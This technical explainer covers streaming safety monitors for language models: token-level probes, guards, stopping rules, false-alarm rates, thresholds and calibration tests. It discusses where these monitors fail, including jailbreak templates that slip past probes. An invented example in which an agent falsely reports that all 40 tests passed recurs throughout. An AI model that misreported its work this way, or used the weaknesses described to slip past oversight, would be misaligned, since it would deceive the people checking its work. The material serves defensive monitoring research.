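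The F1 also doesn't show that the shortcut is gone, and the report gives no matched-pair result for the released guard. In an earlier round, the corrected guard alone had an F1 of 76.3 and a recall of 72.6% on responses whose harm begins partway through. Averaging it equally with the other guard raised the F1 to 81.0 but lowered recall on those responses to 47.6%, and they are the cases that most need a streaming monitor. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the corrected guard more weight when catching harm early matters more than overall F1.

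### Forecasting harm or recognizing it

The labelling methods give different targets at the same words in the false test report. The outcome probabilities come from the earlier invented example.

| Method | "and" | "tests" | "passed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label copied from the finished report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives in a false sentence (FineHarm) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuations plus a judge (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
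| Average of continuations (StreamGuard) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Onset built into the text (HaloGuard 2.0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues' method uses the targets in the first row but gives little weight to tokens where the probe's score is low.

Onset labels suit properties that become settled at a particular word, such as a false claim about a test result. The developer can take a real log and the opening of a report that the agent wrote, then have the agent complete the report once truthfully and once falsely. The developer then knows where the false claim starts, and the two reports are identical up to that point. If the agent needs an instruction to write the false version, the developer should remove it before recording the hidden states, so that the probe can't detect the instruction instead of the false claim.

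The softmax-weighted loss is better for harms that build up over many sentences, such as instructions for a weapon. People often disagree about which word makes such instructions usable, but they agree more easily on whether the whole response is harmful. The training data still need safe responses to the same prompts, or the probe may learn to classify the prompt instead of the response. When a policy requires a label for each part of a long response, sampling continuations and scoring them with a judge can supply the labels without human annotators, but this takes a lot of computation.

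If the partial text does not yet determine the property and the developer wants an early warning, the right training target is the average label over continuations sampled from the monitored model. Kavumba and colleagues show that guards built on other language models can be trained on their targets, but those guards still learn to forecast what the four models that wrote the continuations would say.

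None of these methods directly labels an intention to mislead. Copying a label to every token would be correct if the label recorded an intention that the model had from the first word. But a probe trained on labels that record only whether the report turned out false would learn to predict that outcome, even if the developer called it a deception probe.

A monitor that cuts off responses without further checks should usually recognize harm rather than forecast it, because acting on a forecast also cuts off honest reports. Forecasting makes more sense when even the first harmful token is unacceptable, as with a command that deletes files, or when an alarm triggers only a mild action, such as holding back the next sentence for a check.

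Probes take little compute to run, so a developer can train both a recognizer and a forecaster on the same hidden states. A single probe trained on both kinds of target would give scores that are hard to interpret, because 0.60 could mean that harm is likely to come or that the text so far is borderline. With separate probes, the recognizer should score close to 0 at "all 40 tests" and the forecaster should score 0.60, and both scores would be correct.

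## Turning scores into a decision to stop

A monitor that reads every token produces hundreds or thousands of scores for one response, but the service can stop that response only once. Lenin and colleagues write that "a probability per token is not yet a decision"; the developer still has to choose how to combine the scores and how high the result must be before the monitor acts. Stopping is usually final, so a low score at a later token can't undo it. The false positive rate that matters to users is therefore the share of harmless responses that trigger an alarm at even one token.

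### A false alarm rate per token and per response

Suppose that on harmless text a probe's score crosses the threshold at 1 token in 100,000, and that every token is an independent chance. The probability that a 1,000-token answer triggers at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

The monitor wrongly stops about 1% of 1,000-token answers and 9.5% of 10,000-token answers. Lowering the rate for 1,000-token answers to 0.1% would require a probe that wrongly flags no more than one token per million.

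In practice, scores at neighboring tokens are correlated, because their hidden states share nearly all of their prefix. A harmless paragraph about poisons, for example, may score high for a whole sentence. If the false alarm rate per token stays the same, this correlation makes wrong stops rarer, because the same number of false alarms falls on fewer answers. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000 tokens and 90% of false alarms are followed by another at the next token, so that they come in runs of ten on average. About 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would then be stopped, compared with about 1% if the scores were independent. If all the tokens in an answer crossed the threshold together or not at all, 1 in 100,000 answers would be stopped. The chance of a wrong stop can never exceed the sum of the per-token chances, which is 1% here, so a developer who knows only the per-token rate can use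 that sum as the worst case.

Correlation between tokens also makes false alarms harder to filter out. If tokens were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut wrong stops from 1% to about 1 in 10 million. When false alarms come in runs averaging ten tokens, the same rule removes only single-token runs, and wrong stops fall from 0.10% to 0.09%.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACE* how much difference repeated checking makes. They tested Kelp, which reads hidden states, by applying the same threshold of 0.5 either to the score at the last token or to the highest score at any token.

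| Model that wrote the responses | Test set | False positive rate, last token | False positive rate, any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| InternLM3-8B | WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The false-alarm rate rose every time, but it never tripled. If each token had an independent 3% chance of triggering a false alarm, nearly every long response would have triggered one, so Kelp's scores for tokens in the same response must be strongly correlated. Length still seems to matter, because most of the false alarms on S-Eval, from both Kelp and the detector built by Garg and colleagues, came from the longest fifth of the harmless responses.

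Checking less often gives a monitor fewer chances to flag a response. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) treats how often to check as a setting to choose along with the threshold and the way of combining scores. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks once per sentence, or perhaps 40 times in 1,000 tokens. On average over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point.

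Checking less often doesn't help much if the classifier is unreliable on partial text. On Yu and colleagues' test set, the version of Qwen3Guard built for finished text had an F1 of 95.3 on complete responses. When they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at least once.

### Rules for combining the scores

The choice of rule determines how much harmful text a monitor needs before it can act. Suppose that a probe gives each harmless token a raw score of −4 and each harmful token +8, and that the monitor acts when the combined score is above 0. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and +8 to 99.97%. If the last 16 tokens include k harmful ones, their average is

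(8k − 4(16 − k)) / 16 = 0.75k − 4

With five harmful tokens the average is −0.25, and with six it is +0.5, so the rule fires after six. Suppose instead that the harmful part of the answer is only three tokens long, perhaps a name or a quantity, with harmless text before and after it. The average then never rises above −1.75, so the monitor misses the answer even though the probe scored each of the three tokens as almost certainly harmful.

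| Rule, with the threshold at 0 | Harmful tokens in a row before it fires | Can it catch a three-token answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 1 | Yes |
| Two scores in a row | 2 | Yes |
| Running average that gives each new score a weight of 0.1 | 4 | No |
| Average of the last 16 scores | 6 | No |

**The highest-single-score rule** is the fastest, but one stray score can stop a harmless answer. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each token's score with a threshold of 0.5 before releasing the token. In one example, a model wrote 424 tokens about online violence, including the phrase "violent rhetoric", and the highest score was 0.0036, so the user received the whole answer. The example was chosen to show the monitor working, so it doesn't indicate how often harmless answers get through.

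A monitor can wait for two high scores in a row before it stops the output. Qwen Team use this rule for Qwen3Guard-Stream and call it debouncing, after the circuits that ignore the flicker when someone presses a switch. The rule removes isolated mistakes but delays the stop by one token. The monitor can't act on a single harmful token, such as the "passed" that makes the agent's test report false, unless the next token also scores high.

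**Moving average.** Cunningham and colleagues average 16 scores during training, but their live monitor uses a running average, which needs to remember only one number:

sₜ = γzₜ + (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the raw score of the new token, sₜ is the running average, and γ is the weight of the new score. With γ = 0.1, the average in the example after k harmful tokens is 8 − 12 × 0.9ᵏ, which first exceeds 0 when k = 4. A smaller γ gives earlier scores more weight. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested values from 0.1 to 0.7, and detection got worse with every increase. The paper's conversations about biological and chemical weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for short answers.

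**Several supporting segments.** A probe can react to a single alarming word, as when a novelist asks for help naming a fictional disease. To prevent this, a probe by He and colleagues scores a whole conversation by averaging its eight highest 16-token averages, so a harmful verdict needs support from eight windows of text instead of one. During training, they also penalize uneven scores within harmless texts.

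The paper reports a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate, compared with a probe of Cunningham and colleagues' design. The figure is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain reported beside it is the difference between scores of 65.35 and 82.15. The AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed most of the improvement. The gains were much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens.

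One short passage can supply all eight windows. A window ends at every token, so six neighboring harmful tokens appear together in 11 successive windows. The rule applies only in training. The live monitor uses the running average, so the gain comes from a probe that learned to give steadier scores. Eight windows worked better than 16. The probe still raises false alarms on long harmless discussions full of technical terms, including advice on winning a computer game about spreading a disease.

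**Cumulative risk.** Garg and colleagues' detector, TRACE, estimates at each token the chance qₜ that harm appears there, given that it hasn't appeared before. The total risk so far is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

This is the same calculation as for repeated false alarms. The monitor stops the response when R reaches 0.5. It can catch a short answer, since three tokens with a q of 0.21 are enough. But R can never fall, so small risks add up. If every token of a harmless answer had a q of 0.001, the monitor would stop it at token 693. For a 2,000-token answer to finish, its average q has to stay below about 0.00035. Garg and colleagues trained the detector on at most the first 2,048 tokens of each response, so a service that allows much longer answers should check false alarms on those answers separately.

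TRACE had a higher F1 than Kelp in five of six comparisons and a lower false positive rate in five. On S-Eval, TRACE flagged 2.7% of Llama's harmless responses, while Kelp flagged 12.2%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because TRACE also has a small network that carries information from token to token, and Garg and colleagues' version of Kelp didn't reproduce all of Kelp's published results.

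HaloGuard 2.0 combines two of these rules so that it can act on short answers. Lenin and colleagues required every candidate rule to be able to fire on a harmful response of one to three tokens. They point out that window averages do well on public test sets because nearly all the unsafe responses there are long, and the overall F1 hides the failure on short ones. Their guard stops a response if either

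- one token has a score of at least 0.975, or
- two tokens in a row have scores of at least 0.70.

The first part catches a brief answer with high scores, and the second catches longer passages with moderate scores. In the worked example, the guard would trigger at the first harmful token.

The rule can't make up for a guard whose scores are wrong. On 12,347 test responses, HaloGuard missed 19.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. The test sets contain many deliberately difficult cases, but a public service couldn't cut off one harmless answer in seven. Lenin and colleagues also found that choosing a separate threshold for each test set would have raised the average F1 by about three points. They didn't do this because live requests don't come labelled with the test set they resemble.

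### The cost of each mistake

How high the threshold should be depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the response will be harmful if it continues, C_stop the cost of stopping a harmless response, and C_leak the cost of letting a harmful one through. If the monitor stops the response, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop. If it lets the response run to the end, the expected cost is p × C_leak. Stopping is cheaper when

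p × C_leak > (1 − p) × C_stop

which rearranges to

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_leak)

| Cost of a leak compared with a wrong stop | Stop when p is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 1/2 |
| 10 times as high | 1/11, or 9.1% |
| 100 times as high | 1/101, or 1.0% |

If a leak is ten times as bad as a wrong stop, the monitor should stop responses even when they are about 90% likely to be harmless. The agent's report has an outcome probability of 0.30 at "I ran the test suite and", so the formula would stop every report there, including the 70% that would have been true. A developer who finds this absurd may have overestimated how bad a leak is, or may need an option between stopping the report and letting it finish.

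The p in this formula is a forecast, so it should come from a model that predicts harm, such as Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard, rather than one that detects harm already in the text.

### What an alarm means when harm is rare

A monitor's score is rarely the p that the formula needs, because harmful exchanges are much rarer in real use than in training data. Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, this gives

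| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Only 90 of about 1,090 alarms are correct, which gives the monitor a precision of about 8%. If a leak is ten times as bad as a wrong stop, stopping the response is justified when the chance of a leak is above 1/11, or about 9%. An alarm from this fairly accurate monitor doesn't quite meet that threshold. If a leak is 100 times as bad, an alarm clearly justifies stopping.

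The same correction applies to a single score. It is easiest to make in odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

live odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live use / odds of harm in training)

If half of the training exchanges were harmful, the training odds of harm are 1, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9. If the live odds are 1 to 9,999, the same score means odds of about 0.0009, or less than one chance in a thousand. The score has to be about 0.999 for p, the probability of harm, to reach 1/11. This correction assumes that harmful exchanges in live use resemble the harmful ones in training, and that harmless exchanges resemble the harmless ones. A developer can check this only on real traffic.

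This is one reason the thresholds in working systems differ from 1/11. Taken as a probability, HaloGuard's threshold of 0.975 would mean a wrong stop is 39 times as bad as a leak. Lenin and colleagues chose it for its results on their test sets, without weighing how bad each error is.

### When waiting is better

The cost formula compares stopping now with never stopping. A streaming monitor can also wait for another token and decide then. If the next words are harmless in themselves, waiting has almost no downside, and they may show where the response is going.

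In the invented example, the agent has written "I ran the test suite and", and the outcome probability V is 0.30. We assign a loss of 1 to a wrong stop and 10 to a false report.

| What the monitor does at "and" | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stops the report | 0.30 × 10 = 3 |
| Stops it now | 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Waits for the next phrase, and stops only if it is "all 40 tests" | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |

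Half of the runs don't continue with "all 40 tests", and they are all honest, so the monitor lets them finish. In the other half, V rises to 0.60 and the monitor stops the report, which is a mistake in 40% of those runs. Waiting for one phrase reduces the expected loss from 0.7 to 0.2.

If the next token does no harm, waiting for it can't raise the expected loss for a monitor with access to V. The expected value of V after the next token equals its current value, so a monitor that always stopped one token later would wrongly stop just as many harmless responses. The monitor can do better by continuing whenever the new token makes harm less likely.

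At "all 40 tests", waiting is no longer harmless, because the next word is "passed" in 60% of runs. Stopping there has an expected loss of 0.4, while waiting for the next word and showing it to the user has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the monitor should stop. In general, it should wait while the coming words are safe to show and stop just before the first word that isn't. A forecast of the harm of the whole continuation isn't enough to identify that moment, because the monitor also needs an estimate of how soon the harm would begin.

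### Holding back a short buffer

The service can make waiting safer by holding back the newest tokens. If it holds back 25, the monitor can read 25 tokens past each one before deciding whether to release it. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, the text starts reaching the user half a second late and then arrives at its normal speed.

With this buffer, the 16-token average in the worked case fires at the sixth harmful token, before the user has seen the first. The two-in-a-row rule also no longer lets a harmful token reach the user. At "all 40 tests", the monitor can wait for "passed" or "ran" and stop only the false reports, which lowers the expected loss in the invented example to zero. The whole report is shorter than 25 tokens, so the monitor can score it as a finished text. But a buffer doesn't help a rule that never fires, so the 16-token average still misses the three-token answer.

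Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe kinds of harm, because without one the user has already seen everything written between the onset of the harm and the alarm. Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence until it has passed their guard's check. While the guard checks one sentence, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, so the check normally adds no pause after the first sentence.

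That holds only if the monitor keeps up with the model. On one high-end graphics processor, HaloGuard takes 23.7 milliseconds to score the next token of 64 responses at once. A model that writes 50 tokens per second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so over 1,000 tokens the guard falls 3.7 seconds behind, which is too long for a half-second buffer to cover. Probes rarely have this problem. Shu and colleagues report that theirs takes less than a millisecond per token.

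### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

A monitor can also send uncertain cases to a second classifier. In the same example, a leak is a loss of 10 and a wrong stop is a loss of 1. Suppose a perfect classifier adds a loss of 0.01 per check. Letting a response continue has an expected loss of 10p, where p is the probability of a leak, so checking is better once p exceeds 0.1%. Stopping without a check is better only when p is above 99%. Real classifiers make mistakes, which narrows the range where a check is worthwhile, but a developer can still set the threshold for a check far lower than the threshold for a stop.

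Yu and colleagues train their guard to output one of three labels, "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". The service's operator can choose whether an uncertain label leads to closer monitoring or an early stop.

Cunningham and colleagues use two stages to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads every exchange as the model writes. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

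final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so with a threshold of 0 the response would continue. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing.

The system ran in the background on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would be marked for refusal, or roughly 1 in 110 of those sent to the classifier.

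The main gain was a reduction in computation. An earlier two-stage system screened everything with a small language model, which accounted for about 77% of the system's total computation. The new system uses the probe instead and needs about an eighth of the computation. Two earlier designs had lower refusal rates, at 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. The paper doesn't report how many of the refusals were correct. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 refusals could be correct.

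A second stage can improve precision considerably. In the base-rate example, the monitor raised 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a second classifier confirms 95% of the correct alarms and rejects 95% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 8% to 63%. This works only if the second classifier doesn't share the probe's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with an external classifier. They measured this on requests for help with weapons, though, so it is weak evidence about harmless text, where the false alarms arise.

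A stronger classifier helps when the text contains evidence that the probe can't interpret, but after "all 40 tests" it can't predict the next word any better than the probe can. If the service holds the text for one more word, the classifier can compare "passed" with the two failures in the log.

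## Checking that early warnings are real

Suppose a monitor stops the agent's report at "all 40 tests", one word before it becomes false. The monitor may have raised the alarm because the log and the text so far made a false ending likely. The alarm may also come from the prompt alone, the length of the report or chance, and a good score on finished texts doesn't rule these out. A developer can test for each of them, starting with the prompt because that test takes the least work.

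### Detection against the share of the response read

The developer runs the monitor on the first 10% of each test response, then the first 20%, and so on, and plots how well it separates harmful responses from harmless ones at each point. The curve should start at 0%, where the monitor has only the prompt, because only the rise above that starting point can come from the response.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for five text classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and obtained 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a language model, labeled 3.66% of the responses as complying with a malicious request. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, its labels matched those of two human annotators 95% and 93% of the time.

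Each prompt already had a label, "malicious" or "benign", from its source dataset. These labels matched the judge's on only 50.46% of pairs. Unrelated labels with the same frequencies would match on about 47%, so Cohen's kappa is 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Nearly all the disagreement comes from malicious prompts that received safe responses. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe, but the published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful responses came from malicious prompts. The "malicious" label also has two meanings, and about five in six of these prompts have it because they try to override a model's instructions, which need not involve asking for anything harmful. The prompt label is therefore a poor reason to block a response, although it helps predict which responses will be harmful.

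The prompts that lead to harm also vary by model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful response from at least one model and 159 from exactly one. Only 18 got a harmful response from all seven, or 3.5% of the 509. Developers should therefore measure the prompt-only starting point on responses from the model they plan to monitor.

Mishra and colleagues score the classifiers by AUPRC, roughly the precision averaged over every level of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs in the test set.

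| Classifier, after further training | Prompt only | Prompt and full response | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 6% |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 71% |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 | 72% |

After 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of them, the prompt alone gave more than half of that performance. If LAYA were at 90% of its final score after 30% of the response, it would have made about two thirds of its possible gain from reading the response. Llama Guard most clearly benefits from seeing the response, with its score rising from 0.05 to about 0.78. All the prompt-only figures may be too low, because Mishra and colleagues trained the classifiers on prompts with full responses and then tested them without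 the responses.

The result shows that the first third of a response is usually enough to predict how these exchanges will turn out. Much of the evidence probably comes from whether the model is refusing. In the paper's example, one answer opens with "I can't help with" and the other with "Sure! Here is how to". The classifiers take text as input, so the curves don't show whether hidden states contain an earlier or better signal.

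The curves also can't show how a monitor would handle harm that begins late, because Mishra and colleagues didn't mark where the harm starts. Reported rates of late harm in this kind of data differ widely. In the first HaloGuard 2.0 corpus, 97.8% of unsafe responses were unsafe from the first token. Li and colleagues, who built Kelp, had a language model find the first harmful word in their samples, and it was among the first ten words in 1.25% of them. Part of the gap must come from how each group defined the start of the harm, so developers have to check how often harm begins late in their own data.

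A live monitor also can't measure what share of a response it has processed, because the final length isn't known yet. Thirty percent is 6 tokens of a 20-token answer and 600 tokens of a 2,000-token one, so the developer should plot the curve against the number of tokens as well.

### Measuring the delay from the onset

The delay is the position of the first alarm minus the position of the onset, and it shows whether the alarm came before or after the harm. The alarm's position counted from the start of the response doesn't show this. Counting in words, an alarm at "tests" has a delay of −1 and an alarm at "passed" has a delay of 0.

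Qwen Team measured something close to this for Qwen3Guard-Stream. People find it hard to agree on the exact token where harm begins, so annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead. The team dropped responses on which the annotators disagreed. In about 86% of the remaining 813 responses, the guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence. Another 569 samples included the model's written reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these samples.

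The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of these responses. A rule that flagged every response immediately would score about 91%. A fair test of timing needs safe responses, harmful responses that become unsafe at different points, and a threshold that the developer fixes in advance.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set up such a test for a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. For each of 3,630 prompts, they sampled ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens from three open models. A language model marked the first token of each loop, and reviewers checked the marks in the test data by hand. De Negri and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm.

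Linear probes were compared with a length rule that fires only on the last token of a response that has reached the length limit. A separate calculation showed how often random alarms would come before the onset.

| | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the length rule | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Length rule's first alarm came before the onset | 0% | 0% | 0% |
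| Random first alarm came before the onset | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Probe's first alarm came before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Probe's median delay | −172 tokens | −137 tokens | +108 tokens |

The length rule can never give a warning, but its AUROC matches or exceeds the probes'. Even random alarms had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because looping responses all run to the limit and so have more chances to produce a high score than most healthy responses, which are shorter.

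The probes on Apertus and Llama raised alarms well before most loops began, and far more often than chance. The Mistral probe is better at detecting a loop that has already begun. On prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the first alarm came before the loop began only 20% of the time for Llama and 12% for Mistral, so a developer should also test timing on new kinds of prompts.

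Some of the early warning may still come from length. On Apertus and Llama, most healthy responses have ended by the time a loop typically begins, so being unfinished is itself evidence of trouble. Comparing the scores of looping responses with those of healthy responses still running at the same position would help separate the effect of length from other signs of a coming loop.

Comparing the median alarm times of two monitors can also mislead when they catch different cases. Garg and colleagues found that on one model's harmful responses, Kelp first raised an alarm at a median of 10.8% of the way through the response, and their own detector, TRACE, at 17.0%. But TRACE caught 87.0% of the harmful responses, with a false positive rate of 8.1%, while Kelp caught 82.4%, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. If the additional responses that TRACE caught turned harmful late, they would have raised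 its median without making it slower on any response that both caught. The developer should compare delays on the responses that both monitors catch, and report the missed ones separately.

Whether an alarm before the harm begins counts as a success depends on what the monitor is meant to do. Qwen Team train their guard to recognize harm already in the text, so they give such an alarm no credit. Kavumba and colleagues train theirs to forecast harm, and count an alarm before the first unsafe sentence the same as one within it. Early alarms on harmful responses are good evidence of forecasting only if the monitor gives fewer of them on harmless responses to the same prompts. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless responses can test this.

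### Whether early scores are good probabilities

A forecaster's scores should also be correct as probabilities, so about 30% of prefixes that score 0.30 should end in harm. A developer can check this by grouping prefixes by score and position, then comparing each group's average score with how often harm followed. The monitor must not stop any responses during this test, because a response it cuts off has no outcome to compare.

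Huang and colleagues built ProbGuard to make such forecasts. At each step, it takes in the monitored model's 50 most probable tokens and their probabilities, rather than only the token the model wrote. It is trained to predict, for each prefix, the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge model labels unsafe.

Huang and colleagues report two measures of error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the guard's score and the sampled share. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the mean share within each of ten score bands. After ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's responses to one set of prompts, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and a calibration error of 0.025. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of the 13 other methods on that set, had 0.115 and 0.098.

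This is good evidence that a guard can learn calibrated forecasts from a few tokens, but most of ProbGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream probably comes from the training target. Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to judge the text so far, so its scores were not meant to match the outcome probability. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of ProbGuard that received only the written tokens, and its errors were 0.016 and 0.018, almost the same as the full version's.

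Some of the remaining error is sampling noise. Huang and colleagues compared their 16-sample targets with estimates from 128 samples and found a typical difference of 0.071. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.005 (0.071 squared) against the 16-sample targets.

The calibration tests cover only the first 5 to 20 tokens. Huang and colleagues also had ProbGuard act after ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's responses to six kinds of jailbreak prompt. On average, 0.75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46% without a guard. Every prompt in that test was harmful, so the results don't show how many harmless answers the same threshold would stop.

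### The movement check

Scores can be calibrated at each position and still change in the wrong way from one position to the next. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a test for this that needs no knowledge of what the correct scores would have been. It adds up the squared changes in the score over a text. If the scores are correct probabilities and end at 0 or 1, the average total is

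E[(V₁ − V₀)² + (V₂ − V₁)² + …] = V₀(1 − V₀)

The proof uses the rule that the expected next value of V equals its present value, so the average squared change in one step equals the average of Vₜ₊₁² minus the average of Vₜ². When the steps are added, everything cancels except the average of the final V² minus V₀². The final V is 0 or 1, so its square equals itself, and its average is V₀. The total is therefore V₀ − V₀², or V₀(1 − V₀).

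The invented test report starts at 0.30 after "I ran the test suite and". It then moves to 0.60 or 0, and either change has a square of 0.09. In the half of the runs at 0.60, the next word takes V to 1 with probability 0.6 or to 0 with probability 0.4:

0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.12

The total is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, which equals 0.30 × 0.70.

If a probe overreacts to "all 40 tests" and jumps to 0.90 instead of 0.60, its average movement is 0.39, almost twice what it should be. If it underreacts, rising only to 0.45 or falling only to 0.15, the average is about 0.17. Augenblick and Rabin also expect beliefs to move too much when someone neglects the base rate, and too little when someone clings to a first impression. For comparison, the forecasts of a large group of people predicting political events moved 20% more than they should have.

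Random jitter also produces too much movement. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², the error adds 2σ² to the movement at every step. With a standard deviation of 0.02, this adds 0.4 over a 500-token response. A developer can tell jitter from overreaction by using only every twentieth score. The extra movement from jitter should fall to about a twentieth, while the movement from an overreaction that lasts for a sentence should remain.

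Responses vary a lot, so the test needs many of them. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using an ordinary significance test only when the total movement across all responses is at least 3. That takes about 15 responses if the starting probability is 0.30 and about 300 if it is 0.01.

Opposite errors can cancel out in the total. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A probe whose score moves too much at each alarming word but too little at a full set of instructions could have the right total. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes a companion test, which checks whether the current score predicts the next change, and applies it to the reasoning of language models. In a plot of the next change against the current score, the slope should be zero.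 A positive slope means that high scores tend to rise further and low scores to fall further, while a negative slope means that scores tend to move back toward the middle. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses both tests on an agent's changing beliefs.

The movement check can't detect a monitor that ignores the response. If a guard scores every report 0.30 until the outcome is known, its average movement is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², which is again 0.21. A score that stays at 0.50 also passes, whatever the true rate of harm, because the squared change at the end is always 0.25. So the developer still needs the ordinary comparison of scores with outcomes.

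The timing of the movement shows how much warning the monitor gives. With correct scores, 0.09 of the 0.21 (43%) comes at "all 40 tests" and the rest at "passed". For the guard that stays at 0.30, none of the movement comes before the outcome. No monitor reading the same text can do better than 43% here, so that is the standard for judging a real monitor.

### Cases that an average hides

The cases that matter most for a streaming monitor are often rare, so they have little effect on an average over the test set. The developer should report results on them separately.

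**Late onsets.** The developer can group harmful responses by the number of tokens before the onset and report recall and delay for each group. Estimates from small groups are imprecise. For example, with 50 late-onset responses and a recall of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. If a public dataset has too few late-onset responses, the developer can write a safe opening and have a model continue it harmfully, as in the corrective data for HaloGuard.

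Rules that average over many tokens can miss short harmful answers, as the three-token example showed. The developer should group results by the length of the harmful passage rather than the length of the whole response.

**Harmless texts with alarming openings** show whether the monitor reacts to a topic or to harm. The developer needs many of them because false alarm rates have to be low. Even if none of 3,000 such texts triggers an alarm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

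*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how much these groups can differ. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, with each probe reading the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreak templates such as role play, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
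|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests caught inside a jailbreak | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed both problems. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but flag even more harmless prompts. Giving the probes more capacity didn't reliably help either, and on OLMo3 it made detection worse.

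Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. In the missed jailbreaks where the original request could be found word for word, the probe always fired somewhere in that request. But the highest score in a prompt was also above the threshold for every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 in both the missed requests and the harmless prompts. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Doda's conclusion that evidence of harm is visible in the request and fades by the last token. The probes were also trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little.

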